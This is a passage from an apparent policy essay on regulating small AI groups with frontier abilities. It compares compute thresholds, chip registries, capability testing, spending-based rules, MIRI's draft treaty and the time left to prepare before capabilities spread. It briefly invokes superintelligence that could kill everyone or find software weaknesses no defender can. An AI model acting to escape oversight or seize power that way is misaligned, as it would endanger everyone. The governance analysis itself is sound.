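Lawmakers may be more likely to raise thresholds. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's review and the EU's definition both refer to the frontier, which keeps moving up. Officials will raise the threshold if they want to regulate only the largest developers, and lower it if they want to regulate a fixed level of danger. The AI Act directs the Commission to update its threshold for better algorithms and hardware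 so that it reflects "the state of the art", which could justify either change.

Another approach is to monitor hardware without regulating everyone who uses it. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations were then ordering over 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. The example group has about 1,400 GPUs, so the registry would not include it, but a rule that applied at 1,000 would. Today such a rule would also include many ordinary businesses. Cloud companies also offer their customers privacy. Netflix can use Amazon's machines, even though the two compete directly, because Amazon can't see what Netflix is doing on them. A government could learn from a count of chips and hours that a group existed, but not that the group had found a better method.

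### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test, whatever its size. This remedy best fits the example group, since it would cover a cheap model with frontier abilities and leave out an expensive one without them. The EU can already do much of this without a new law, because Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold.

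The main difficulty is deciding which developers must have their models tested. Including every developer would mean testing thousands of harmless models, but including only large ones would make the rule depend on size again. A compromise would be a cheap screening test for every released general-purpose model, followed by a thorough test for those that score near the frontier. The screening could cost as little as Land's run on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although those puzzles measure reasoning, not danger. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs experts, secure facilities and careful handling of the results.

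A test can also come too late or never happen. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. If the group keeps its model private, no one outside can screen it. Only the group's own staff might know of a danger, so legal protection for employees who report one could be more useful here than any threshold. The state laws protect such employees, but mainly at developers above 10^26 FLOP. Extending the protection to every AI developer would impose little burden, though it would help only if one of the 40 was worried enough to speak up.

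### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating companies instead of models, for example based on how much each company spends on AI research and development. A company's security, internal use of AI and handling of incidents affect all its models, so it makes sense to inspect the whole company. A company also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models.

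If such a law applied at $1 billion of spending a year, it would reach SSI long before SSI had a product, provided the spending assumed for SSI is about right. That is an improvement on a revenue test. But the law would miss the example group, which spends a twentieth of that amount. To include the group, the limit would have to be below $50 million a year. A limit that low would also cover MiniMax and Z.ai, which spend more than that on research compute alone, and many of the neolabs. The 29 neolabs counted earlier had raised an average of about $790 million each, or nearly $160 million a year if spread over five years.

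A light duty for such companies might still be reasonable. They could register, name someone responsible for safety and report any model that performed near the frontier, while annual audits remained for the largest companies. But spending would show only which groups could afford expensive research, not which one had succeeded, and it would miss a group that needed even less money.

### MIRI's draft treaty

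MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, goes much further. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors can monitor.

The example group's largest run would exceed the main limit by a factor of 3.6, and its hardware is nearly 90 times the amount that requires registration. The treaty would therefore catch the group whether or not it had a better method. It would also forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training and require every frontier laboratory to stop making larger models. People would lose much of the benefit they hope for from AI, and countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. MIRI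 considers these sacrifices worthwhile because it expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

Compute limits alone wouldn't stop people from finding methods that need less compute, so the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or weaken the limits. This part bears directly on companies such as Flapping Airplanes, but it is also the hardest to enforce. A researcher can test an idea on a small model with only a computer, without the large supply of electricity that a data centre needs, so inspectors would have to rely largely on what people told them. The restriction would also apply to work that scientists now publish freely, some of which helps make AI safer or cheaper for ordinary uses.

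### A method that needs almost no compute

Byrnes objects that these measures could do little against the method he expects. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data centre is and what code it runs, because so many people could use that method without one. He also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate published experiments with toy models that discussing it wastes time.

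Byrnes also thinks campaigns against large language models could backfire, because researchers who want to replace these models can present their work as the safe alternative. He says almost everyone he can think of who is pursuing a more powerful paradigm already does this, using words such as "robustness" and "controllability". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken. A law aimed at language models could also backfire, by moving money and talent towards the methods he fears most.

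But his compute estimate may be wrong. Greenblatt estimates that the first expert-level version would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. If Greenblatt is right, present laws would apply to that first run, even if later versions needed less compute. How useful these laws are therefore depends on who is right about the brain.

Another reply is that even a temporary delay has value. Heim describes control of compute as a way to gain time, and both he and his interviewer expected it to stop working within a decade or two as training became cheaper. Byrnes partly accepts the value of delay, since he would prefer AGI to come later and calls some regulation slightly helpful. MIRI's supporters could answer him that research limits can slow progress without stopping every hobbyist, because most advances build on others' published work. That is plausible for a method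 with many parts, but much less so if one person can find the missing idea.

### The time between a warning and wide access

The remaining remedy is to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and to prepare before they do. If a large developer encountered such a capability first, it could warn the government, which could then strengthen its defences before smaller developers caught up. Pilz and colleagues recommend setting up ways to share this information, and acting early where attack is much easier than defence.

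How long this period lasts depends on how expensive the first model was. Suppose access is wide once someone can train an equivalent model for $100,000, which buys 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP at the example group's prices. If everyone knows the method from the start, the wait in years is

log(first developer's compute ÷ 7.2 × 10^22) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

| First model | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year |
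|---|---|---|
| A Grok 4-sized run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.1 years | 3.8 years |
| The example group's largest run, 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Byrnes's new paradigm, 2 × 10^22 | No time | No time |

A discovery by the example group would therefore leave less than half as much time to prepare as the same discovery by a large laboratory. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods, and secrecy could lengthen them.

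The period is useful only if someone gives the warning. The accord's signatories at least have regular contact with the government, and California's law already requires large developers to report on risks from internal use. The example group has no such contact, and outside the EU none of these rules requires it to tell anyone. If it said nothing, governments might not learn of the capability until another group used it, and by then the period would be over.

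Heim and his interviewer think that once a capability has spread, the only lasting protection is for governments and other legitimate organisations to keep better AI than criminals have and use it to stop attacks. Both found this frightening, because people might be too slow to follow what the defending systems were doing. This protection also depends on the defenders staying ahead, so it would be lost if a small group overtook them.

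Governments can make some preparations without knowing who will be first. They can have hospitals and power companies use existing AI models to find and fix insecure software now. This protects equally against a new hacking capability from OpenAI and one from a group of 40 people the government has never heard of, though it helps little against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses no present model can.
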